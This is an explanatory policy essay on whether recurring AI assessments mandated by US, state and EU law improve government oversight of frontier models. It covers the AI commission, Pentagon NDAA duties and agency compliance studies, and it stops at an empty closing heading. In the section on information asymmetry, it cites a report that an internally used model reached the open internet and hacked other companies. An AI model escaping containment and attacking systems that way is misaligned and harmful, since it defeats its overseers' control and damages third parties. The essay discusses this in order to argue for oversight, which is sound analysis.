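# Do recurring government assessments required by law improve oversight of fast-moving AI?

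## What a recurring mandated assessment is

A recurring mandated assessment is a study that a legislature requires a public body, by law, to repeat on a schedule or whenever a stated event occurs. The United States Congress has required one on climate change since 1990. Such requirements are newer for artificial intelligence. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2021, the annual US defence policy law, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfake technology every year for five years, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004*. Lawmakers have since turned to recurring assessments for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though statutes differ on which models qualify.

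Legislators cannot test AI models themselves, and what the best models can do changes within months. A law that requires new expert findings on fixed dates therefore looks like a way to keep up. Supporters expect it to improve oversight, which is a legislature's or regulator's ability to learn what is happening, judge it and change it. Sceptics expect little more than paperwork, and some would rather have officials supervise AI companies directly.

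A recurring mandated assessment is easy to confuse with several related practices. Developer disclosure is information that an AI company must write about its own models and give to government or the public. In an assessment, a public body makes the judgments, though it may rely heavily on what companies disclose. Nobody has to update a one-off study when the technology changes. A committee holds a hearing when it chooses to, and the result is testimony, with whatever analysis the witnesses bring. Agencies also publish research that no law requires, and they are free to delay it, drop it or change its subject.

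### Four types of reporting requirement

These assessments belong to a larger family. A reporting requirement is any legal duty to send information to a legislature, and Congress receives thousands of reports a year from agencies and courts, as the Law Library of Congress noted in *A Primer on Congressionally Mandated Reports and How to Find Them* (2024). Congress's own policy researchers, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), sorted the requirements into four rough types:

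- Notifications inform Congress of an action shortly before or after an official takes it. Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, the Secretary of the Navy may keep a ship deployed overseas beyond a set limit, but only by writing to the defence committees with the reasons and the expected end date.
- Descriptive reports supply facts about what an agency has done. A 2018 law on opioids had the Attorney General report each year on the number of suspicious drug orders that came to the government's notice, and on the response.
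- Plans set out how an agency will reach a goal. In 2017 Congress gave the Secretary of Veterans Affairs 180 days to explain how the department would change its computer systems to process education claims electronically.
- Studies and evaluations examine a problem that legislators do not yet understand well, often with recommendations. The 2019 NDAA set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review advances in the field and send recurring reports to Congress and the President.

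A recurring assessment of AI is a study, so it is not well suited to a regular schedule. In the laws that the Congressional Research Service examined, studies were commonly one-time products, while typical recurring reports were status updates, spending figures and annual summaries. An agency that counts suspicious drug orders each year can rerun the previous year's query, but an agency that assesses what the best AI models can do, and how dangerous that is, has to redo much of the work each time.

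A law can also set an event trigger, which makes a report due whenever a specified event happens. *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* (Marchsteiner, 2021) gives the example of the US health secretary, who must explain certain public health declarations to Congress within 30 days of making them. Such a requirement may produce many reports, one, or none, depending on how often the event happens.

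### The parts of a clause

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 provides a short example from climate policy. It requires a federal council to prepare an assessment "not less frequently than every 4 years" and submit it to the President and Congress, according to the clause quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007). The assessment must interpret the findings of the federal research programme, discuss their uncertainties, analyse effects on agriculture, energy, health and other fields, and project major trends 25 to 100 years ahead. Congress thus specified the author, recipients, frequency and contents, but not the form, and officials proposed to satisfy the clause with 21 separate reports.

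The Congressional Research Service described the trade-offs involved in each part. Some clauses require only a "status update", while others list every component and subcomponent the report must contain. A detailed list makes it harder for an agency to skip what Congress cares about, but it also creates more work. The author is most often a Cabinet secretary, sometimes "in consultation" with other departments or outside experts. Congress can also have another body review the work. For example, a clause in a 2018 aviation law required that an agency's strategy for its transport security inspectors go to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, and gave the GAO 180 days to review it.

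The recipient named in the law affects who sees the report. Officials generally refer a report addressed to "Congress" to a single committee in each chamber, so other interested committees may never get it. In many cases, the law also used to have to require publication expressly, because agencies, unlike the GAO, did not have to release such reports. Congress changed this default in December 2022 with the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act. The Law Library of Congress explains that the act requires agencies, with some exceptions, to send mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online. If a subject involves secrets, the clause can call for an unclassified report with a classified annex, so that more people can read the main text. This matters for frontier AI because an assessment may touch on weapons or cyberattacks.

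Congress usually sets a deadline as either a calendar date or a number of days after some event, such as 180 days after enactment. A calendar date is predictable, but it leaves the agency less time if the bill passes late. Counting from an event protects the agency's working time, but the deadline can be hard for congressional staff to track, especially if the event happens inside the agency. Occasionally Congress sets no date and instead limits spending until the agency delivers the report. For example, the Army could spend no more than half of its 2018 funds for upgrading one type of armoured vehicle until it delivered a strategy for the upgrade.

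The laws that the Congressional Research Service read set a frequency, or cadence, ranging from monthly to every five years, most commonly annual or quarterly. Some clauses also have a sunset, a date on which the duty ends unless Congress renews it.

### Why a duty in statute binds

Congress also asks for reports outside statutes. A committee usually explains a bill in a committee report, which is distinct from the mandated reports that agencies write, and may use that document to direct an agency to study something. According to Marchsteiner, a reporting requirement binds an agency if it is in a statute but not if it appears only in a committee report, though the agency may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the committee.

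Committee reports are not law because they do not go through the process the Constitution requires, in which both chambers pass a text and present it to the President. They count as legislative history, which the GAO's opinion *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* (2008) described as "informational and not legally binding". But if a statute clearly adopts an identifiable outside document, the adopted text is binding too. The GAO concluded that seven spending provisions had done this.

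A lawsuit over the FBI's response to the 9/11 Commission depended on the distinction between a law and the statement accompanying it. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the commission's recommendations, and a statement accompanying the law directed the bureau to report its findings within a year. Campaigners who thought the report had ignored evidence sued in *Lawyers' Committee for 9/11 Inquiry v. Wray* and lost. The court held that the law itself only funded the review, so the FBI had no legal duty to report on it.

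Even a binding duty to produce an assessment does not ensure that it appears on time, and courts may not always enforce the duty. In the climate case, the assessment due in November 2004 had not appeared by August 2007, and the court ordered the government to produce it by the end of May 2008. But this was one trial court's ruling, on what the judge called a matter of first impression (one without binding precedent). The ruling also relied partly on the public's right to comment on a related research plan, which a law that only requires a report would not provide.

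The quality of a required report is even harder to enforce in court. A treaty-like compact let citizens of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands move freely to the United States, and Congress ordered annual reports on how the compact affected Hawaii and US territories such as Guam. The executive branch submitted one in 1989 and then nothing until 1996, after the affected governments had gone to court. Those governments complained that the 1996 report was inadequate. In *Guerrero v. Clinton*, Judge Rymer (1998) held for a federal appeals court that judges could not review the report's adequacy, because it had no legal consequences and Congress had "no obligation to consider, let alone act upon" it.

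### How many requirements exist

The best-known recent count of reporting requirements comes from the Congressional Research Service, which found 3,359 in the laws of the 115th Congress (2017–2018). Its analysts searched for subsections that paired a word such as "report", "study" or "briefing" with a word for Congress or its committees, then examined each result. More than half of the requirements came from two omnibus spending acts and two National Defense Authorization Acts. One-time reports were the largest group.

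The figure is a rough minimum. The keyword search misses requirements with unusual wording, and it left out reports that agencies must publish without sending them to Congress, requests in committee reports, and amendments to older requirements. The count also doesn't show how many reports follow, since an annual duty produces one every year and a duty that isn't triggered produces none. Many duties in spending acts lapse with the fiscal year, though some return in the next act. The CRS warned that the pattern might not hold for other years.

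No complete inventory exists to check the CRS count of 3,359 against. The Clerk of the House publishes an annual list, from which the Congressional Data Coalition extracted 3,297 mandates in *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026). The two totals are close only by coincidence, because the CRS counted duties that Congress created in two years, whereas the Clerk lists what agencies owe under laws of any age. Marchsteiner notes that the Clerk's list is not meant to cover reports owed only to particular committees. The coalition compared the list with 1,057 reports that agencies had deposited in the government's online collection and found no entry for 395 of them. Some of those are probably failed matches, since the coalition relied partly on a language model to pair the records. Its strongest evidence of omissions is 68 unmatched reports for which the agency cited a law that appears nowhere in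 the Clerk's list.

Better figures may come from the *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, which requires agencies to list their recurring reports in their annual budget papers. The Act's definition of recurring reports includes those requested in committee reports, so the lists will mix binding requirements with non-binding requests.

### From mandate to effect

For an assessment to improve oversight by informing a decision, seven things have to go right, and it can fail at any of them.

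1. Mandate. The duty has to exist in law and point at a question worth answering. A clause that asks for an "update on AI" invites a list of meetings.
2. Access to data. The authors need evidence that bears on the question. Much of the evidence about frontier AI sits inside the companies that build it, and a duty to write about a model does not by itself confer a right to examine it.
3. Analysis. Someone has to turn the evidence into a judgement about what is dangerous, how sure the authors are and what could be done.
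4. Delivery. The report has to reach the right people while it is still current. Its lag, the time between the last data it uses and its delivery, starts running when the authors stop collecting.
5. Reading. A legislator, an official or a member of their staff has to take in the findings.
6. Decision. Somebody with authority has to use them in choosing what to do.
7. Effect. The choice has to change something outside the building, such as how a company tests a model before releasing it.

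Marchsteiner (2021) explains in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* that a report addressed to the House as a whole needs a physical copy and a cover letter with an original signature. It typically passes through the offices of the Speaker, the Parliamentarian and the Clerk before it reaches a committee. The Parliamentarian and the Clerk keep no copies, and the *Congressional Record* prints only an abstract. During a long Senate recess, reports addressed to that chamber wait with its Parliamentarian until senators return, so an agency can meet its deadline weeks before any committee has the text.

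Oversight has improved when a legislator or regulator learned something from the assessment and used it in a decision that an outsider could identify, such as a line of questioning at a hearing, a clause in a bill, a budget change, or a new rule for developers. A decision not to act also counts if the findings informed it. Box-ticking is producing a report that meets the wording of the law but informs no decision, even if the report is punctual and well written. Failing to deliver a report at all is non-compliance rather than box-ticking.

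This test would miss some real benefits. The Congressional Research Service notes that a duty to notify Congress may discourage officials from doing things that would anger legislators, and that having to write a plan can force an agency to deal with something it would rather ignore. Either can happen even if nobody reads the document. These effects should count where there is evidence of them, but they are hard to observe and shouldn't be assumed whenever a report goes unread.

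The opposite mistake is to credit a report with every decision that follows it. Congress appropriated aid for Guam's migration costs in 1995, six years after the last report. The Interior Department and Congress had kept in touch by other means. If a report had arrived on time in 1994, it would have been easy to credit it with that aid.

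## AI assessments required by law and what has come of them

Most laws requiring AI assessments are too recent to judge by their results. A national commission has finished its work, and the first round of a report on catastrophic risks is complete. Several Pentagon deadlines passed in 2026 with no public information on whether the department met them. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require reviews, but most of these are not yet due. The longest record is for a more modest requirement that federal agencies describe their own use of AI.

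### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Leaders of six congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Unlike most of the bodies that later AI mandates relied on, the commission had its own staff and budget. It delivered what the law required, publishing an interim report in November 2019, several batches of recommendations during 2020 and a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021. It closed that October.

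The commissioners drafted legislative text for many of their recommendations, and some quickly became law. They wanted the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the department's top leadership, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 placed it under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The same act set up a task force to plan a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, another of the commission's proposals. In *Congress Gets Serious about Artificial Intelligence*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, an interviewee called that year's AI legislation the most substantial package Congress had yet produced.

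Beyond these cases the commission's influence is harder to trace. It urged large subsidies for American chip factories, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided them, but chipmakers and the bill's sponsors had been pressing for the money anyway. Congress did not create the White House technology council or the academy for government technologists that the commission proposed. The commission also wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, which meant $4 billion in 2023. The President's request for that year was $1.8 billion, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

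Some of the gains did not last. In 2022 the Pentagon replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with a new office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who at first also reported to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the department moved that office down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon. The commission also warned in 2021 that a shortage of AI talent was among the greatest obstacles to making the department ready for AI by 2025, a finding the GAO cited in its review of the Pentagon's AI workforce. The shortage persists in at least one place that matters for oversight. By February 2026 the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight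 office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

The commission is still the clearest American case of a mandated AI study that changed the law. But it was temporary, and when it closed, no other body was required to update its findings.

### A catastrophic-risk report every ten years

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, created a recurring duty for the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks of global catastrophe. The act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The Secretary had to report to Congress by December 2023, a year after enactment, and must report again every ten years. The report had to include experts' estimates of the risk over the next 30 years,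 with likelihood and consequences shown separately.

The department gave the research to a centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline set by law. Its researchers took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and included it as one of the six hazards they assessed. They largely treated AI as something that could make other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, more likely or more severe, and they stressed how uncertain any estimate was.

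This duty was met, but late. The next report is due by law in 2033, when RAND's chapter on AI will be nine years old. Congress set the same ten-year interval for every risk on the list, though it suits supervolcanoes better than AI.

### How agencies carried out earlier AI duties

The best evidence from a larger sample is *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a study of how federal agencies responded to three earlier legal instruments: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho divided the texts into 45 requirements, each an instruction that some office "shall publish" or "shall review" something. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one, and could verify fewer than 40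 percent.

The researchers looked more closely at two of the requirements. The 2019 order led to a requirement that agencies publish plans for regulating AI, and about 88 percent of the agencies that were probably covered had not done so. The 2020 order required agencies to inventory how they used AI. The researchers checked up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had published no inventory, including some whose use of machine learning was publicly documented.

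Lawrence and colleagues counted an action as unverified if it left no public trace, so the true compliance rate may have been higher. They acknowledge this, but reply that the laws required public reporting, so a missing document is some evidence of noncompliance. That is a good answer for the plans and inventories, but a weaker one for an instruction that an agency "shall consider" something, which an official could obey without publishing anything.

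The study blamed thin staffing, a lack of committed leaders and vague drafting. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier version of the same research, referred to a "leadership vacuum". Because of the vague drafting, agencies could not always tell whether a requirement applied to them. The GAO later found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies which of them had to write the regulatory plans. The GAO recommended that the office send out a list, and the office disagreed.

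The GAO could question officials as well as search websites, and in 2023 it found somewhat better compliance. Of the 23 large civilian agencies it reviewed, ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. But their inventories of AI uses were poor. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses in total, and only five gave complete information for every entry. Two inventories listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

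The audit produced 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2024 the GAO had marked four as carried out. A year later the total was still four, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One of those four was for the White House budget office to publish a timetable for its AI guidance. The auditors closed it because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained such a timetable. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The 2025 review also counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements and ten groups with some role in overseeing or advising on them. Officials at the budget office and the science office declined to meet the auditors, though the science office sent written comments.

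Compliance rose sharply under Biden's order. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined what agencies had done by October 2024 to follow the order and the budget office's instructions for carrying it out. Of the large agencies, 86 percent had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The comparable figure for the plans due under the 2019 order was 12 percent. Part of the increase may come from comparing different groups of agencies, since large agencies have more staff to do this work. Even so, 19 of the 24 largest agencies met the deadline and the other five were only weeks late, which suggests that White House pressure matters a great deal.

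Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. About two-thirds of agencies had made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budget papers, and 89 percent of the new chief AI officers already had another senior job.

Listing its own software is a fairly easy task for an agency, because it doesn't require confidential information from an AI company or a prediction of where the technology is going. If half of the agencies did not publish a list, there is reason to expect trouble with harder assignments, especially those that come without staff to do them.

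### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress required an AI assessment in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 37 AI-related sections in the act. The section closest to an assessment of frontier AI is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

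The law required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at any intellectual task. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, examine what adversaries are doing with it, and draw up a strategy for keeping humans able to override it.

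The Deputy Secretary must report on all this to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The Section 1535 committee must meet at least once every three months and expires on 31 December 2027. Because the law requires only one report, this is a one-off study, and a recurring assessment only in the sense that the committee keeps meeting.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that the arrangement is strong enough for the task. Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. Depending on when it first convened, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members run large parts of the armed forces and could easily pass the work down to subordinates, who might write something that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later.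 The law sets no deliverable for the eleven months between the report and the expiry date, so the commentary suggests that this time could be useful if Congress keeps asking questions.

The mandate gave at least one senator something specific to ask about almost eleven months before the report was due. In a letter of 3 March 2026, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, though the department does not have to answer a letter from one senator. Banks suggested topics that the statute omits or mentions only in general terms, including how China might sabotage American AI development, whether AI could rapidly speed up AI research, and how anyone would detect a secret data centre.

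As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence showing whether the department had set up the committee or held a meeting. Cameron Stanley, who is a member by law as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, testified to a House subcommittee six weeks after the April deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described seven flagship AI projects and the military's plans for data centres but did not mention the committee. None of this proves that the department missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee's creation, and the report itself will be the first firm test.

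### Assessing the models the military uses

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the same act, covers AI that the department already has. It creates a cross-department team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security, documentation and ethical principles. The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

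| Duty in the FY2026 NDAA | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the steering committee (section 1535) | 1 April 2026 | Date passed, completion unconfirmed |
| Set up the model assessment team (1533) | 1 June 2026 | Date passed, completion unconfirmed |
| Update Congress on security rules for AI contractors (1513) | 16 June 2026 | Date passed, delivery unconfirmed |
| Brief Congress on isolated test environments for AI (1534) | 1 August 2026 | Date passed, delivery unconfirmed |
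| Report on AI security threats and defences (1512) | 31 August 2026 | Date passed, delivery unconfirmed |
| Name lead offices for different uses of AI (1533) | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Steering committee's report (1535) | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Finish the assessment framework (1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Finish assessing major AI systems (1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

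The final date comes more than two years after enactment, and the systems are already in use. Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, had more than 50,000 users, and that Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of Operation Epic Fury. The department's general platform for frontier models had more than 1.2 million users. Some delay is reasonable, since officials need time to design good tests and Congress often sets deadlines that agencies can't meet. But under this schedule, a system could be used in a war and updated several times before the law requires anyone to finish assessing it.

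The definition of a major system also leaves gaps. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year and a failure or breach of the information system it affects could do serious harm. Systems used purely for research or testing are exempt. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, a very powerful model might be available to only a few people, so the rule could exclude some of the cases that matter most.

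Congress may not see the assessments either. Section 1533 entitles the defence committees to a briefing within 30 days after the department completes each of four milestones, but the briefing is about the "status" of the work, and no clause requires the department to hand over its findings on any particular system. If the department never completes a milestone, no briefing on it is due, and lawmakers would have to infer the failure from the missing briefing.

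Section 1533 requires reports on a fixed schedule only after the team closes on 31 December 2030. Another part of the department then takes over the team's work, and the Secretary must report every year for three years on what that successor is doing.

Section 1542 of the act also adds AI investments to an existing annual assessment of U.S. Cyber Command's budget powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The intelligence agencies have a looser duty under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Each agency head must track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness, but the section doesn't require a report to Congress.

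The Pentagon's priorities may matter more than any of these dates. A January 2026 strategy from the Secretary of Defense put speed first, and in June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its procurement rules so it could bring in the newest models quickly. The section 1533 team has until June 2027 to finish its framework, and Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was coordinating the two efforts.

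While those duties were pending, an outside audit by the GAO in October 2026 found problems with staffing and collaboration. The GAO said that the forum where officials settle responsible-AI issues needed defined roles and a set meeting schedule. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI. The audit was requested in a Senate committee report, not required by statute.

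### Yearly reports on autonomous weapons

Congress has expanded the reporting it requires on autonomous weapons over three years. The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this for an urgent military need.

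The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The next year's act added annual reports, through the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon had approved and deployed, including any that had received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act then required written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. The first two annual reporting cycles should be complete or nearly complete by December 2026. The reports go to the defence committees, and there is no public confirmation that the committees have received them.

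The combination is better designed than most of the AI mandates. The questions are narrow, the department has all the facts, and two of the three duties are triggered by events rather than dates. But Basumallik and colleagues found a gap. The department does not have to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end, and a waiver from an earlier year may not appear in the current annual report. They suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver is extended.

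The briefing requirement that Congress set in 2023 may already have had an early test. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Any change to the directive would trigger the briefing.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

Two annual bills would add more AI reports. On 5 August 2026 the Senate's intelligence committee sent its version of the intelligence bill to the full Senate, with a whole title on AI. The committee describes the contents in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026):

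- Section 705 would have the Director of National Intelligence report to the intelligence committees on any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it, on a recurring basis.
- Section 709 would require an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology.
- Section 702 calls for a review of how intelligence agencies use AI to choose targets for lethal strikes, with a report to the committees and policies to reduce the risks.
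- Sections 707 and 708 order research on whether AI could escalate a conflict by accident, and on what happens when hostile AI systems interact with American ones. The committees would receive the findings.
- Section 710 would have the National Security Agency evaluate whether the government's process for handling newly found software flaws copes with flaws in AI.

Sections 705 and 709 are the most interesting of these for oversight, because the information would arrive before a decision was final. The export clause might also create a lot of work if it covered many licences. The same bill would repeal older reporting requirements that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

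The defence bill was less settled in July 2026, with separate House and Senate committee versions. According to Basumallik and colleagues, these included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, and on adversaries' AI capabilities. The House text would give the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, while the Senate text would write much of the policy into law. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would make preparing for artificial general intelligence a standing duty of the Pentagon's AI office.

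None of these clauses is binding yet, and provisions often change or are dropped late in the process. The previous year, negotiators released their compromise defence bill, which included the steering committee, only in December, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. Some other proposals would have the government act on developers directly, through audits, licences or resident evaluators. The White House's Super Intelligence Force might also act on them directly. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, described it as a way to carry out an accord with six AI developers.

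### Reviews in California, New York and the European Union

The federal duties above mainly concern the government's own use of AI or threats from abroad. State and European laws regulate the companies, and the reviews of those laws are mostly about whether the rules are still appropriate.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Most of it requires developers to disclose information, but it also gives three state offices yearly duties that begin on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the safety incidents reported to it,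 with names removed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

None of these is due yet, though the first deadline is less than four weeks away. Preparations for the Department of Technology's part have begun. Stanford HAI lists a September 2026 paper in which Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan make recommendations for the department's workshops on carrying out the act.

It may help that the department's question is modest. An official can work out whether a computing threshold still covers the intended models, and a legislator who gets the answer knows which line of the statute to change. But a review of definitions will not measure how dangerous the models are. The incident summaries provide better evidence of danger, but they depend on what companies report, and removing names will make it harder to see whether one developer accounts for most of the incidents.

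New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and publish an annual report. The first report is not yet due. A permanent office with one subject could build expertise that an occasional working group would lack.

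The European Union's AI Act has the most elaborate schedule. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must consider once a year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. By August 2028 it must evaluate whether its AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If a review shows that the law needs changing, the Commission is expected to propose amendments.

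Only the yearly check has fallen due so far. The Commission held a public consultation on both lists in the summer of 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether it delivered formal findings to the Parliament and Council. The check also misses much of what worries people about frontier AI, because both lists describe possible uses of AI systems rather than the capabilities of new general-purpose models.

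## The case that recurring mandates improve oversight

The argument for recurring mandates has four premises. First, AI developers and government agencies know more about AI than legislators do. Second, a legal deadline makes an agency study a subject it would otherwise postpone. Third, repeating the study builds staff, methods and a series of results that people can compare over time. Fourth, publishing the findings lets everyone see whether the government acted on them. Different writers supply different premises, and much of the recent support is for continuous government measurement of AI, which governments could also secure in other ways.

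### What legislators cannot see for themselves

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem an information asymmetry. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that policymakers were "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" how fast AI is taking over AI research. It pointed to a recent case in which a model that OpenAI was using internally reached the open internet and hacked other companies. According to the institute, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a worse possibility, in which a developer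 builds and releases a model capable of catastrophe without officials knowing about it.

The political scientist McCubbins argued in *Abdication or Delegation?* that agencies don't monopolise information, since members of Congress also hear from their staff, interest groups and private citizens. He thought legislators found it harder to judge which information was accurate than to obtain it. In his view, they don't have to master the technical details, as long as they learn enough to tell whether an agency is serving their interests.

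McCubbins was writing about agencies in general, and the other sources he listed are weaker for frontier AI because an interest group can't test a model that a company hasn't released. But he was right that more facts are not enough. An assessment has to give legislators a judgement they have reason to trust. If its findings were already in company publications, the press or hearing transcripts when it arrived, it did nothing to close the gap. Anyone could check this by comparing the assessment with those sources.

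### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress oversees agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators actively look for problems. The article's examples, as listed in Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, are reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, then waits for complaints.

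McCubbins and Schwartz defended Congress against critics who saw few patrols, meaning routine reviews of agencies, and concluded that legislators were neglecting oversight. They argued that legislators sensibly preferred alarms, meaning complaints from citizens and interest groups. A complaint shows that a problem matters to voters, fixing it earns a politician credit, and the people who complain do most of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins later added that alarms were probably better at making agencies comply.

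A recurring mandated assessment is a patrol that Congress orders someone else to carry out. The theory fits imperfectly because it is about Congress watching agencies, while in a frontier AI assessment an agency mostly watches companies and their technology. But legislators face the same choice between looking regularly and waiting for someone to complain.

Alarms work when somebody notices a harm and has a reason to report it. A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty automated decision can complain to a member of Congress. But if a company has an unreleased model that could help someone make a biological weapon, outsiders may not know the model exists, and nobody has been hurt yet. Overseers might not learn of the danger until a disaster happens.

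Those who raise alarms may also be biased. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) points out that they are by definition groups with a stake in the agency's decisions, so their reports are not always credible. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) discusses the economist Canice Prendergast's analysis of one such bias, which is that people complain when an official wrongly refuses them something but not when an official wrongly grants it. AI regulation could easily have the same problem, since a developer will protest if officials hold up a safe model but not if they approve a dangerous one. The paper also describes a "boy who cried wolf" problem, in which someone with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the people in charge stop listening.

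Congress could get better warning of AI dangers by requiring developers to report them. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a bill that would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Institute for Progress says the bill would cover models used only inside a company, including any shown to be capable of greatly speeding up AI research. These reports could warn the government before anyone was hurt, but they depend on the company looking for the problem, recognising it and reporting it honestly.

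Scheduled government assessments are therefore better suited to harms that outsiders can't see, provided the assessors have inside access. Reports from insiders can cover the time between assessments. The argument for scheduled assessments would be much weaker if leaks, incidents and independent researchers kept revealing dangerous capabilities first, and the assessments only repeated what was already known.

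### Deadlines for work that agencies would postpone

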